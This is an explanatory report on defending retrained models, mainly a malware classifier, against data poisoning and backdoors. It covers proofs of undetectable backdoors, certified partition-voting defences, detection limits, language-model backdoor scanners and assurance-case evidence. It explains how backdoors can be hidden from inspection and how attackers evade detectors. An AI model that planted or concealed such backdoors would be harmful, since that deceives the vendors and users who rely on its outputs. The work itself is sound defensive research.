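| Experiment or example | Poisoned share of the training data |
| --- | --- |
| SilentCall's main models | 50% |
| Khilar's trigger phrases | 12.5% |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' own backdoors | About 5% |
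| Yan and colleagues, moderate training | 3% |
| Yan and colleagues, conservative training | 0.5% |
| Running example, 1,000 of a week's 200,000 files | 0.5% |
| Souly and colleagues' largest model, 250 documents | 0.00016% |

A smaller share of poisoned data doesn't always leave a weaker trace, because a successful backdoor must change the model somehow. But detectors that look for unusually large weight changes or well-memorised examples may do worse when nearly all the training data are clean. A vendor can test its detectors by planting harmless backdoors in copies of its own model, using realistic amounts of poisoned data, and counting how many the detectors find. The results would be more relevant than detection rates from someone else's models, although they would cover only the attacks the vendor thought to imitate.

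The published false-alarm rates are also uncertain. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, or about 11 false alarms a year for a vendor that retrains weekly. For Khilar's corrected alarm, tested on six clean models, the limit is 39%. The vendor can improve on these estimates with fairly little effort by running the detector on past versions of its own model, if it has good reason to think they were clean.

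Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who sets a model's weights directly can hide some backdoors from every efficient inspection. Those proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison the training data.

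## What can be proved: undetectable backdoors and certified training

Experiments measure how well scanners detect the backdoors that researchers tried. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a given kind. Some proofs show that an attacker with enough control over training can hide a backdoor from any practical inspection. Others guarantee that a small number of poisoned files can't change a model's answer, even if nobody detects them.

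### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem. Whether a backdoor is undetectable also depends on what the bank can examine. With query access, the bank can submit any application and see the model's answer. With full access, it also has the model's weights and the training data.

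The construction for testers who can only query the model works for any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature. A tester would have to forge one to see any difference, so a held-out test or shadow run has practically no chance of exposing the backdoor. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. However, someone who can read the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

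Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be undetectable even to an inspector with full access, for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. To notice the pattern, an inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For one of the networks, the problem is finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which are regular grids of points.

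Recent progress against lattice cryptography doesn't undermine that assumption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with special algebraic structure, but the proof relies on arbitrary lattices. Other findings in the same release strengthen the case that problems on unstructured lattices are hard.

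The lattice-based backdoor has a different weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful manipulations than the key provides. The paper's own construction works for many deep networks and hides the backdoor even from an inspector with unlimited computing power, apart from a small statistical error. It needs a fixed random first layer, and its key lets the attacker produce very different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but not choose the output. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends full-access undetectability to standard image classifiers whose weights the attacker can edit, though the edited models lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy.

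### An attacker who supplies only data

All these attackers train the model or edit its weights, so the undetectability proofs don't apply to the malware author in the running example, who can only submit files. Goldwasser and colleagues write, without proving it, that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because statistical methods have found traces of poison in trained models.

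Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a narrower result about attackers who work through labels. Let V(x) be 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker supplies examples labelled according to V. The trained model responds to triggers it has never seen, so it has learned V from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can run the same training and learn V too. If V is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor by poisoning.

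Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers defined on lists of 16 numbers. An easy rule depended on one secret position in the list, and a hard rule on a secret combination of all 16. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. Both stayed at about 50% on the hard rule, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

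Before promoting a model, a vendor has no labelled examples of triggers. In one experiment, Kaneko generated them by running a trigger-reconstruction method on the poisoned model. These examples were enough when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, but most runs failed with ten. The proof also covers only identifying what a backdoor responds to, not detecting whether a model has one. It excludes attacks that hide information in the training inputs instead of the labels, so it appears not to cover Severi and colleagues' attack, which uses correct labels.

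| What the attacker controls | Known result | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole of training, including the random numbers | Can hide a backdoor from every efficient inspection in some kinds of network | Whether this is practical for large language models |
| The finished weights | Can do the same in standard image classifiers | Whether it is possible without losing accuracy |
| Mislabelled training data | Can't make the trigger rule harder for a defender with examples to learn than it was to install | Whether a defender without examples can always detect the backdoor |
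| Correctly labelled training data | No comparable theorem in either direction | Whether such an attacker can evade every efficient inspection |

For a vendor that trains from scratch, the undetectability theorems matter mainly if an attacker breaks into the training system. They are more worrying for a team that fine-tunes a downloaded model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but its weights don't change under ordinary gradient-based training. A team would probably notice if its model didn't improve at all, but it can't assume that further training will remove a backdoor.

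### What a detector has to assume

Even a detector with unlimited computing power needs a definition of what to detect. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the training data alone can't provide one. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing any labels, and trained a model on the altered collection. Adding a hat to another picture then tended to make the model classify it as a cat. The altered pictures were plausible, since cats occasionally wear hats in photographs.

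The other example is a natural trojan, which nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. If both a planted hat and a natural tennis ball can control the model's output, a detector that looks only at the data cannot, in general, tell an attack from an ordinary feature.

The same problem arises in malware detection. Suppose this week's training set contains 300 harmless files that share an unusual component. The component might be a new software library, or an attacker might have submitted the files to plant a trigger. The files and their labels could be identical in either case. Information from outside the dataset, such as who submitted the files, could help to determine which explanation is correct.

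The argument rests on examples rather than a formal proof. It implies that detectors can still be useful, but that each depends on an assumption an attacker may be able to violate. Some detectors assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model, and others assume that the trigger is small. Jin and colleagues' method assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve performance on clean ones, but some attacks that use correctly labeled examples can violate this assumption.

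Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a certain feature when k training examples contain that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

The argument for this defense is that any feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so a defender should flag that feature first. The defense works well against several standard attacks, but an attacker who accepts a less reliable trigger could choose one weaker than many legitimate features.

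In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) report that weak triggers have a drawback for attackers. They varied the number of poisoned examples in six backdoor attacks on image classifiers. Backdoors made with many poisoned examples were hard to remove but easier to detect, while those made with few were harder to detect but could be removed by a short repair. An attacker who wants to avoid both detection and removal has fewer options than separate tests of each would suggest.

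Their repair method needs a small set of trusted, correctly labelled images. It retrains the model to keep its accuracy on those images while making its internal representations as different as possible from the original's. The method repaired every model they tested and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set for small photographs and 2.5% for ImageNet.

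For the vendor, 1% of a week's 200,000 files would be 2,000 files, which would take analysts more than 330 hours at ten minutes each. A loss of two points would also fail a gate that allows half a point. The trade-off was found in experiments on image triggers, and Lukas and Kerschbaum report that attackers who control the model's parameters can largely avoid it.

### The detection game

Christiano and colleagues ask when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They chose this question partly because the undetectability theorems rule out a general method for recognising a backdoored model before any trigger appears. Their game has four steps:

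1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of random inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

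The defender can win by learning from the suspect function. It draws random inputs, records the function's outputs and uses them to predict the output on the input in question. Since f* nearly always matches f on random inputs, this usually predicts f's output. The defender repeats the process with fresh random inputs, takes the majority prediction and flags the input if that prediction differs from the function's actual output.

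A smaller ε makes a backdoor harder to find with a held-out test but easier to catch this way, because the random inputs are less likely to include any that the attacker changed.

How small ε must be depends on the VC dimension, d, of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best defender with unlimited computing power makes a wrong decision with probability roughly proportional to d × ε. Linear classifiers with 1,000 features have a VC dimension of about 1,000. If ε is 1 in 100,000, the product is 0.01, so the defender would be wrong about 1% of the time, up to a constant factor. A neural network's VC dimension usually grows with its number of weights. With millions of weights and the same ε, the defender could do no better than guess in the worst case.

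Limited computing power makes the defender's task harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. The attacker in that proof chooses the function directly, as someone who trains or edits the model could, whereas a poisoner can influence it only through the data the vendor trains on.

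A method of this kind would monitor live traffic, so it could not approve a candidate before promotion. False alarms are also a bigger problem when triggers are rare. If 1% of ordinary requests set off an alarm, the vendor would have 10,000 false alarms a day to investigate.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A defence can also aim for the right answer without deciding whether an attack has happened. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for tasks with a suitable mathematical structure. If the true function f is linear, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender can choose r at random and query the model on x + r and r instead of x. Each query looks random by itself, so it will probably miss the trigger. Malware detection has no such simple structure, since adding random numbers to a program doesn't usually produce another working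 program.

Partitioning the training data needs no assumption about the true function. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote:

1. Assign each training file to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the file itself. Adding or removing one file then never moves another.
2. Train one model on each part, with a fixed order and fixed random numbers, so that the same files always produce the same model.
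3. Give each new input to all k models and use the answer with the most votes. A fixed rule settles ties.

One inserted or deleted file changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. The most damaging change moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, then after r insertions or deletions:

gap ≥ a − b − 2r

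The answer can't change while the gap is above zero, so it tolerates any r below (a − b)/2.

Suppose the vendor trains 250 models to label files "malicious", "benign" or "unwanted". For one file, the votes are 160, 60 and 30, so "malicious" leads by 100. After 49 changed votes, "malicious" still wins by 111 to 109 at worst. A fiftieth could produce a tie at 110, which the fixed tie-breaking rule would settle. The label therefore tolerates 49 or 50 inserted files, depending on that rule. If "benign" and "unwanted" were a single label, the vote would be 160 to 90, and the result would tolerate 34 or 35.

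Altering an existing file counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the three-way vote tolerates about 25 altered files. An attacker who submits 1,000 files that all land in one part can change only one vote, but the guarantee must also cover an attacker who spreads the files across parts.

The guarantee also helps when the vendor has no clean counterpart for comparison, because the vendor can calculate the tolerance from the votes of models trained on the data it has, including any poison. If the attacker added no more files than the tolerance, removing them all would not change the answer. The answer could still be wrong, since clean models can make mistakes too.

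*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting protects against both backdoors and attacks without triggers, provided that a backdoor's trigger would not fool the models trained without poisoned data. However, each input has its own tolerance, so high tolerances on ordinary held-out files don't show what the tolerance will be on malware with a trigger. The vendor can't calculate that until it has such a file.

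### How the guarantee compares with real attacks

A tolerance of 50 covers attacks that need one poisoned image and is about the number of images that *Poison Frogs* used against a fully retrained network. It is too low for the average of 77 apps in StingRay's attacks on Android malware detection, the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, or the at least 750 examples that SilentCall needed.

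Those attacks targeted single models, so the comparison is probably too pessimistic about voting. The guarantee assumes that one poisoned file is enough to control a model's vote, but in practice an attacker may need several files in each part. The vendor would have to test this before relying on it.

The highest possible tolerance is k/2, when all the models agree. To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted files, the vendor would need at least 500 parts. To cover 1,000, it would need 2,000 parts, each with only 100 of the week's 200,000 files. Levine and Feizi's results show how much accuracy can fall when the parts are this small. In the table, the median tolerance is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have correct, guaranteed classifications.

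| Task and training set | Parts | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Median tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits, 60,000 images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 50,000 images | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
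| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), 50,000 images | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |

Splitting the training data into more parts raises the maximum tolerance, but it also makes each model worse and the votes closer. On the small photographs, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 lowered the median tolerance from nine to five. A single classifier trained on all these photographs can reach about 94% accuracy, so either version would fail the vendor's held-out test.

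Training takes little extra compute, because each example goes to only one model. The 250 photograph classifiers took about two and a half hours in total to train on one graphics processor. Most of the extra compute is needed in service, where every model runs on each request, so a million requests a day require 250 million model runs.

The guarantee also limits what the vendor's models can learn from honest files. If 50 poisoned files can't change an answer, then 50 correctly labelled files from a new malware family can't change it either. A family with five training files can affect at most five of the 250 models, and many families are that small. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly argue that partitioning works well only if common features are enough for good predictions, and that many useful features in real datasets are rare.

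For a vendor that retrains regularly, the tolerance applies to all the poisoned files in the current training set, not to each week's additions separately. If an attacker adds ten files a week and the vendor trains on the last 12 weeks of data, the training set contains 120 poisoned files.

### Stronger certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) increases the tolerance to poisoning without more data by using each example to train several models, according to a fixed pattern.

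Much larger gains are possible if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the files and use labels only from its own part. With 250 parts, Levine and Feizi's version reached 90.3% accuracy on the small photographs and tolerated a median of 124 changed labels. The method wouldn't be safe for the vendor in the example, because the attacker also supplies files.

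*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves the calculation by analyzing the models themselves. The basic method assumes that one changed label can control a vote. If the vendor could prove that each of the 50 votes an attacker needs would take at least three changed labels, the attacker would have to change at least 150 labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partitioning to data whose examples depend on one another, such as connected nodes in a network.

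Such improvements may have a limit. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. For a malware family that takes 1,000 of the 200,000 files to learn, the limit would be around 200 poisoned files, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

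### Certificates for language models

Voting is harder to apply to a language model because each token it writes affects all the later ones, so one changed token early in an answer can invalidate guarantees about the rest. Many changes are harmless, such as starting an answer with a different word. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that poisoning can't change the output, and validity means that it can't produce a particular harmful output.

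One test of validity used an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. Its 50,000 fine-tuning examples were split into 500 parts of 100, and a separate copy of the same 1-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on each part. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent switch to another valid tool call. That is almost the highest number possible with 500 parts.

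The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because the 500 models ran one after another. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median tolerance to 163.

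Guarantees for longer text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preferences between answers into 20 parts and used the parts to train models to be helpful and harmless. With Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the basic method guaranteed that an average of 5.75 tokens would stay unchanged if one example was poisoned, and 0.25 if nine were. Validity guarantees, which ruled out continuing a given unsafe answer, lasted longer, averaging about eight tokens with nine poisoned examples.

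Voting did better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than splitting the data into 20 parts can guarantee against. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models and at most 5.7% on the ensembles. An attack designed with the vote in mind might succeed more often.

These guarantees cover only the fine-tuning data. The 500 tool-using models began as copies of one pretrained model, so a backdoor already in that model could influence every vote. To extend the guarantee to pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain hundreds of separate models, each on a small fraction of the text.

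## The evidence an assurance case needs before promotion

The vendor's candidate scored 95.1% and finished its canary without incident, so the vendor may conclude that nobody has poisoned it. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The candidate passed every gate.
2. A poisoned candidate would probably have failed at least one.
3. Therefore the candidate is probably not poisoned.

The second step is false for targeted poisoning, and people usually leave it unstated. A candidate that wrongly labels ten malicious files a day as safe passes the ordinary gates about as often as a clean candidate, so passing is hardly any evidence of whether a candidate is poisoned.

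The same held-out test results do support a claim about accuracy, such as that the candidate misclassifies at most 5.5% of ordinary files. Dong and colleagues give assurance-case templates for claims of this kind, which concern the probability that a model misclassifies a random input. But the accuracy claim would remain true even if the candidate passed every file the attacker wrote, so the assurance case needs a separate claim about poisoning, with its own evidence.

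### A claim that names the attacker

"This candidate is not poisoned" is a poor claim because the vendor could never establish it. Among 200,000 files from public feeds, there are probably some that somebody submitted dishonestly, and most of them do nothing. A better claim names the attacker, the data they can reach, the behaviour the vendor fears and the risk it will tolerate:

> An outsider who can submit files to public feeds but cannot reach the vendor's systems has not made this candidate pass half or more of the malware in any of 200 listed families. The chance that this is wrong is at most 1 in 1,000. If the outsider has made such a change anywhere else, at most 5,000 malicious files will get through before the vendor withdraws the model.

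The claim as worded leaves dishonest employees and intruders to a separate claim. It uses a threshold of half because the vendor's check of 50 files per family would almost certainly catch a loss that large. With weekly retraining, a limit of 1 in 1,000 per candidate adds up to about 5% a year, so a vendor that finds this too high needs a stricter limit per candidate.

The vendor should name the behaviour it fears, because otherwise it can't say how much of that behaviour is tolerable. The essay *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives a further reason, arguing that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, partly because ordinary models are full of rules that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model answer in Spanish. The essay's claim is too strong, because the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues found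 most of its test backdoors without that knowledge.

### The argument for the malware classifier

The vendor can support its claim with five kinds of evidence: limits on access to the data, limits on what a few files can do, tests of likely targets, a search for hidden behaviour, and limits on the harm after promotion. It should also look for defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a candidate that misses 30 of the 50 test files from a listed family. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim's support, such as test labels that came from antivirus engines the attacker has fooled. Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because every test still passes.

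*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) recommends that only trusted people be able to change or validate training data. It also suggests collecting data at varied times and places, and keeping audit trails that can identify a malicious contributor after an attack. As evidence, the vendor would provide a log of each file's feed, submitting account, arrival date and label source, and show that it limits each account to, say, 20 training files per week.

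These measures keep outsiders away from stored data, but outsiders can still submit files. NIST (2025) recommends records of where data came from and proof that the data have not changed since arriving. This evidence can't show that the submitter was honest. The main defeater is an attacker with many accounts. Fifty accounts could submit the earlier example's 1,000 mislabelled files within a week.

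The earlier three-way vote tolerated 49 inserted files, but its certificate can't show that the attacker stayed within that limit. The vendor has to show this from its access log. Three accounts submitting 20 files each would exceed the limit.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, offer more detailed certificates. Their method trains on random subsets of the data and adds random noise to features, labels and test inputs. The certificate can then specify limits on both the number of corrupted examples and the size of each change. Size limits are useful against an attacker who makes slight changes to existing data, but less so against malware authors, who write entire programs and can change as much as they like. The main defeater for either kind of certificate is an attacker who exceeds its limits. Since voting also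 reduces accuracy, the vendor might keep a single model in service and use the vote as a second opinion on its most important files.

The vendor tests the candidate on the 200 families it lists as likely targets and records the results, but it also needs evidence that the list includes the families attackers choose. It could take its last 20 serious incidents and check how many involved a family that was on the list the week before. If six did, the list covers about 30% of attacks, although with so few incidents the true figure could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The main defeater, or reason the argument could fail, is that the attacker targets a family that is not on the list.

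The vendor runs a scanner on the candidate model and records the result along with the scanner's measured detection rate. A clean result provides very little evidence if that rate is unknown. The main defeater is that a real attack may differ from the ones the vendor used to measure the rate.

**Harm after promotion.** The number of malicious files that get through is the attacker's daily rate multiplied by the days the vendor takes to notice and withdraw the model. At 5,000 files a day, a vendor that notices in 12 hours and withdraws the model in another 12 just meets the limit in the claim. If withdrawal took 24 hours, as it did when OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o, the total would be 7,500. The vendor should therefore use times measured in drills, and should also include the time before the first customer notices an infection, which is hard to measure that way.

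The main defeater is that the older version contains the same poison. Matsuoka warns that an ordinary rollback of an AI agent may restore a dormant malicious state, or fail if the attacker can also alter the backups. If the vendor trains on the last 12 weeks of files, it should keep a version more than 12 weeks old, which can't have learned from any file in the current training set. The next retraining could still teach the model the same behaviour. NIST describes "poison forensics", methods that trace a discovered attack to the training examples responsible, so that the vendor can remove them before retraining.

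### Shared assumptions

The five kinds of evidence are less independent than they look. The table shows three things that several of them need.

| Evidence | Accurate record of each file's source | Correct labels from outside the feeds | Clean older versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited access | Yes | No | No |
| Limited influence | Yes, to limit the number of poisoned files | No | No |
| Tests of likely targets | No | Yes | No |
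| Search | No | Yes, to confirm a suspected trigger | Yes, if the method compares versions |
| Limited harm | Yes, to remove the poison before retraining | Yes, to confirm a reported infection | Yes, to roll back |

Suppose half of attackers get past the access controls, 70% get past the target tests and half get past the search. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate that 17.5% get past all three, but this assumes the failures are unrelated.

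Now suppose that half of the attackers are skilled and get past everything. The other half are crude and never get past the access controls or the search, but 40% of them get past the target tests. The separate rates are still 50% for the access controls, 70% for the target tests and 50% for the search, but half of all attackers now get past all three. Matsuoka similarly points out that many agents exposed to the same compromised component can all fail together.

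A fourth test that relies on the same labels would help little. The vendor would do better to have its own analysts label some of the test files, or to buy some files from a supplier that doesn't use the public scanning service.

### Planted-poison trials

A planted-poison trial measures how often the gate catches poison that the vendor has added itself. The vendor trains copies of its model with known poison, puts them through the gate and counts the catches. A trial has five steps:

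1. Add a known kind and amount of poison to a copy of the training set, and train on it with the usual recipe.
2. Train a matching clean copy on the same data without the poison.
3. Check that the poison worked. A copy that never learned the behaviour shouldn't count as a miss.
4. Mix the copies with genuine candidates and run the whole gate, without telling the analysts which are which.
5. Count the catches for each kind of poison and the false alarms on the clean copies.

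Step 3 matters because installing a backdoor is partly luck, as the repeated SilentCall runs showed.

The results below are invented. The vendor planted four kinds of change in ten copies each.

| Planted change | Copies caught |
| --- | --- |
| Half of a listed family passes as harmless | 10 of 10 |
| Any malware with a certain three-feature trigger passes | 6 of 10 |
| Half of an unlisted family passes | 3 of 10 |
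| One particular file passes | 1 of 10 |

The assurance case should report the gate's catch rate separately for each of the four kinds of copy, because an attacker who knows roughly how the gate works will choose a kind it rarely catches. The gate caught half of the copies overall, but that average would only be useful if attackers chose among the kinds at random. Ten copies of each kind also leave a lot of uncertainty, since catching one in ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%. Including the clean copies, this trial takes 80 training runs, more than the vendor does in a normal year.

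*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) releases a much larger set for language models, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and a matching clean model for every configuration. The paper also tests whether a defender who knows the feared behaviour can recover the trigger. Three mathematical search methods never found it, but they did find other strings that made the models misbehave, much as ordinary jailbreaks do.

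Hughes and colleagues tested a simpler method, ranking about 24,000 random tokens by how often each produced the feared behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added the real trigger to the list and put each token in the position used in training. The result shows that a tester can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably exposes every backdoor.

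Planted attacks may not resemble real ones. Most of the *ToxScreen* models had 10% poison in their training data, and none had less than 1%. An outsider would struggle to reach even 1% at a vendor that collects 200,000 files a week. The vendor should therefore plant as much poison as an attacker could get past its access limits.

A scanner that looks for triggers can miss poisoning that doesn't use one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a published trigger-reconstruction scanner flagged none of 18 language models whose poisoning affected particular tasks and used no trigger. Its median score was slightly higher on clean models (0.169) than on poisoned ones (0.143), so a lower threshold would not have helped. The text it extracted from each of the 18 models did contain fragments of the biased content, so a person reading that text might have noticed something the score missed.

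Published detection rates can also overstate how well a detector will work on someone else's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two rival detectors on their own poisoned models, and both did worse than their original papers had reported. One caught none of the six poisoned versions of a small model.

Real attacks may be cruder than the ones planted in a trial. NIST lists a few, including attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails and the submission of many similar ransomware samples to VirusTotal to get that family misclassified. But the list includes only attacks that were noticed, so careful ones are less likely to appear in it. A trial should include both crude and careful attacks, and the vendor should treat the results as a measure of the gate's power to detect those attacks only.

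Planted copies are dangerous outside the test, so the vendor needs to keep them out of production. It can store them where the serving system has no access, and have that system reject any model without a signature that only the real promotion process can create. The vendor should use a retired malware family as the target, so that a leaked copy is less useful to an attacker. It must also delete the planted files afterwards, or they could end up in the next training set.

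For the same reason, these copies can't go through a real canary rollout. The vendor can replay recorded traffic instead, but that won't show how quickly customers would complain.

### What a clean scan is worth

Let d be the scanner's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a candidate is poisoned after a clean scan:

odds after = odds before × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

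Suppose that 1% of candidates are poisoned, so the odds are 1 to 99. Bullwinkel and colleagues' results for fixed-sentence backdoors give d = 36/41 and f = 0, so a clean scan lowers the probability that a candidate is poisoned from 1% to about 0.12%. If the scanner catches only half of attacks, the probability falls to about 0.5%.

| Assumed detection rate | Basis | Probability of poison after a clean scan |
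| --- | --- | --- |
| 88% | 36 of 41 caught | 0.12% |
| 76% | Lowest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence | 0.24% |
| 50% | Assumption | 0.50% |
| 10% | Weakest result in the invented trial | 0.90% |
| 0% | An attack the scanner can't detect | 1.00% |

The second row accounts only for chance variation. The researchers made 39 of the 41 models themselves, using the same trigger and the same target sentence, so the results are weak evidence of how well the scanner detects other kinds of attack. The scanner also works only on language models, so the malware vendor would have to use its own methods and trial results.

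The 1% starting figure is a guess, and a rather pessimistic one for weekly retraining, since it would imply a 41% chance of at least one poisoned candidate a year if each week's risk were independent. Halving the starting figure would roughly halve every figure in the last column. The guess doesn't affect how much a clean scan changes the odds of poisoning. A clean scan divides those odds by about eight at a detection rate of 88%, and by two at 50%.

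Scanning every week doesn't repeat this benefit. If a scanner missed some poison last week because it can't detect that kind, it will probably miss it again this week, so a year of clean weekly scans may provide little more evidence than one clean scan.

An alarm needs more cautious interpretation than a pass. The scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. At that rate, only about 4% of alarms would be real, because clean candidates are 99 times as common as poisoned ones. If the vendor scanned 52 past versions that it had good reason to trust and got no alarms, the upper limit would fall to about 5.6%, and at least 14% of alarms would be real. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

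The calculation also shows why the vendor's claim differs for listed and unlisted families. If the attacker has changed half of a listed family, the target test will almost certainly detect it unless the test labels are wrong. With a 1% starting probability and a 5% chance of wrong labels, the remaining risk is about 0.05%, within the limit of 1 in 1,000. For everything else, even the lowest risk in the table exceeds that limit, so the vendor must rely mostly on limiting the harm.

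### What published methods and rules ask for

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component in six stages. Several of its requirements would help against poisoning. It requires a log of the decisions made in collecting and processing data, and a separate verification set, hidden from the developers, to test for realistic ways the model might fail. The team must also repeat the deployment stage, including its tests and safety argument, for every update.

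AMLAS assesses data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and a training set can do well on all four while containing a few hundred files from an attacker. In one of its examples, a team checks that its road-sign images cover 43 signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, or 16,856 combinations. None of these would include a sticker that acts as a trigger, because nobody would have thought to list it. AMLAS mentions adversarial inputs at deployment but includes security requirements only where they affect safety.

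Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, note that a security assurance case needs a thorough analysis of threats across the software's structure and at different stages of development. For a retrained model, that analysis should include everyone who can contribute training data. Zhou and Chen also note that assurance cases for machine learning need continuous updating as datasets and performance change.

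*Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out a general framework for assurance cases. Its most useful requirement here is a systematic search for defeaters, which would force the vendor to consider how a poisoned candidate might pass each test. According to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), the framework also requires people to accept any unresolved defeaters explicitly before they complete the case. The vendor would have to state in writing that its target list covers perhaps 30% of attacks and have someone sign that statement.

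One way to score such a case is to count the defeaters the team has resolved, so 11|12 means 11 out of 12. The count can mislead, because the remaining defeater may be the attack that matters most. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites Bloomfield and Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0 and argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. Assurance 2.0 also allows reusable templates, which would suit weekly retraining because the vendor could write the argument once and replace the evidence each week.

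The NIST taxonomy is the most direct about poisoning, but it doesn't set a pass mark. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and cites a proof that defending against subpopulation attacks is impossible in general. It suggests access controls, data cleaning, provenance records and differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on the trained model but may reduce accuracy. It also warns that two common data-cleaning methods failed against correctly labelled backdoor poison in malware classifiers. It notes that attackers in the known incidents relied on the models being updated continuously.

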